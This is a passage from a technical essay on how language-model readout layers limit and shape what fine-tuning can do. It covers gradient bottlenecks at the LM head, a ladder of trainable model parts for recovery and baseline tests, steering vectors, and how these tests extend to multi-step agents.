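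That argument allows any hidden states, but the control freezes them. Suppose four contexts have the hidden states (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and token A should follow the first two and token B the last two. For any linear readout, the logit of A minus the logit of B is u·h + c. This difference sums to 2c over the first two contexts and also over the last two, so it can't be positive for both of the first pair and negative for both of the second. The frozen hidden states are therefore often a tighter limit than the rank of W. They keep s low when training taught the model to use a distinction that the old body represented only in a form that a linear readout can't separate.

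Godey and Artzi mainly study how the readout affects training. The gradient g at the logits has one entry per vocabulary token, but the body receives only Wᵀ·g, which has D entries. In five model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen3, this step removed between 95% and 99% of the gradient's norm. They conclude that the readout is a bottleneck that slows pretraining. To test this, they trained models of about 2 billion parameters with readouts of different ranks. The rank-4,096 model reached the rank-32 model's final loss 16 times faster.

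Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, accepts the measurement but not the conclusion. The gradient for W is g·hᵀ, so the part of g that never reaches the body still trains the readout. When Murugan removed that part from the readout's updates in a small model, the validation loss rose from 2.26 to 2.89. In a somewhat larger model, halving the rank of only the signal sent back to the body raised the loss by 0.06, while halving the rank of the readout raised it by 0.18. Godey and Artzi's low-rank models may therefore have performed worse mostly because their readouts could express less. Murugan's larger model has only 2.26 million parameters, so the relative size of these two effects could differ in larger models.

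The dispute matters for comparisons with LoRA because a new readout learns from all of g, while adapters inside the body learn only from Wᵀ·g. If both train for the same number of steps, the readout may have an advantage unrelated to where the behaviour belongs, which would make s too high. Training each until it stops improving should remove most of that advantage.

### A ladder of trainable parts

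When a new readout doesn't reproduce or recover a behaviour, the researcher can make more of the model trainable, one step at a time. The figures below are for Llama 2 7B.

| Trainable part | Weights | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Readout, rank 16 | 0.6 million | Linear use of the last hidden state, with little room to memorise |
| Full readout | 131 million | Separate weights for every token |
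| Last two layers and readout | 536 million | Nonlinear functions and access to earlier positions |
| LoRA of rank 16 in every layer | 40 million | Repairs to early layers |
| Whole model | 6.7 billion | Any change that training can find |

The steps are ordered by how much of the computation the trained part can affect, so the number of trained weights doesn't rise steadily. For the recovery test, the original, safety-trained and reference models go through every step with the same data. If r is close to zero for the readout and close to 1 once the last two layers can train, the material got most of the way through the network. If the material returns only with LoRA or full training, an early layer probably stopped triggering it. The higher steps can also teach the model more, so the comparison with the reference model matters most there. For the baseline, the useful result is the lowest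 step that reaches the reported scores.

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, give a reason to add a step between the readout and the last layers. They trained small parts of otherwise frozen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, to imitate versions improved by reinforcement learning. Training a single layer, fully or with LoRA, worked at every depth. Adding a fixed vector worked in the lower and middle layers but poorly near the output, where few layers remain to turn the same vector into different effects on different inputs.

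Cai and colleagues then let the strength of the vector depend on the hidden state:

h′ = h + b·σ(a·h),

where a and b are trainable vectors and σ is a nonlinear gate. This improved the results at all four late layers they tested, while a version with the same number of parameters and a constant strength did not. Near the output, the gate's values clustered around 0 and 1, like a switch. A linear readout can vary its corrections with the hidden state but can't switch them on and off. Adding a gate of this kind just before the readout takes about 8,000 weights in Llama 2 7B. If that is enough to raise a low s, the original body had the information and the readout's linear form was the obstacle.

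Cai and colleagues' single-layer results look more favourable than those of Zhu and colleagues, who gained little by training only the last layer. But the former used distillation and the latter used DPO, and the steps of the ladder are comparable only when they all use the same kind of training signal.

### Agents and long reasoning

Nobody seems to have run either test on an agent that works through many steps, or retrained a full readout to imitate a model that reasons at length before answering. The closest result on agents is He and colleagues' edit, which changes whether a model calls a tool, a single decision at the first token of a reply. When they applied the edit on top of DPO training, it improved results for six of nine model-task combinations, so DPO had left usable information in the last hidden state.

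A result for single decisions may not hold for a whole task. If a new readout matches the trained model's choice 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it will match every choice in only 36% of 50-step tasks. Some mismatches will be harmless, but others will lead the agent into situations the trained model would never have reached. The share s could therefore be high for each decision but low for the finished task. Researchers can measure both by scoring decisions on fixed transcripts of the trained agent and then running each model on the whole task.

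In long transcripts, a readout can also score well just by recognising late steps, if the agent usually asks for permission near the end of a task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in probes that predict whether a model will recover the right answer. Its control shuffles the labels only among hidden states at the same position, so a probe that merely recognises the position does no better than the control. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.28 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The same shuffling would work for an agent's steps.

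Even if a small trainable part imitates a reasoning model, the change may not be shallow. Cai and colleagues recovered over 85% of the gain from reinforcement learning on most tasks with one fixed vector per layer. These vectors contain a tiny number of weights but act throughout the network. *INTACT* (2026) describes a small encoder that reads a frozen model's hidden states and reproduces the effect of its early written reasoning steps. The encoder made four frozen models more accurate and shortened their outputs by changing their computation, without changing any of their own weights.

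Imitating a behaviour also doesn't show how training produced it. On a science benchmark, Cai and colleagues trained eight sets of vectors in turn, each at right angles to the earlier ones. The first reached 67.5% accuracy and the eighth reached 62.0%, so many different changes can produce nearly the same gain. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports that distillation and supervised fine-tuning steadily add attention heads that contribute to reasoning, while reinforcement learning adds some and prunes others during training. Its evidence comes from Qwen models and one Llama model. A readout-only baseline has none of these new heads, even if it reaches the same score.
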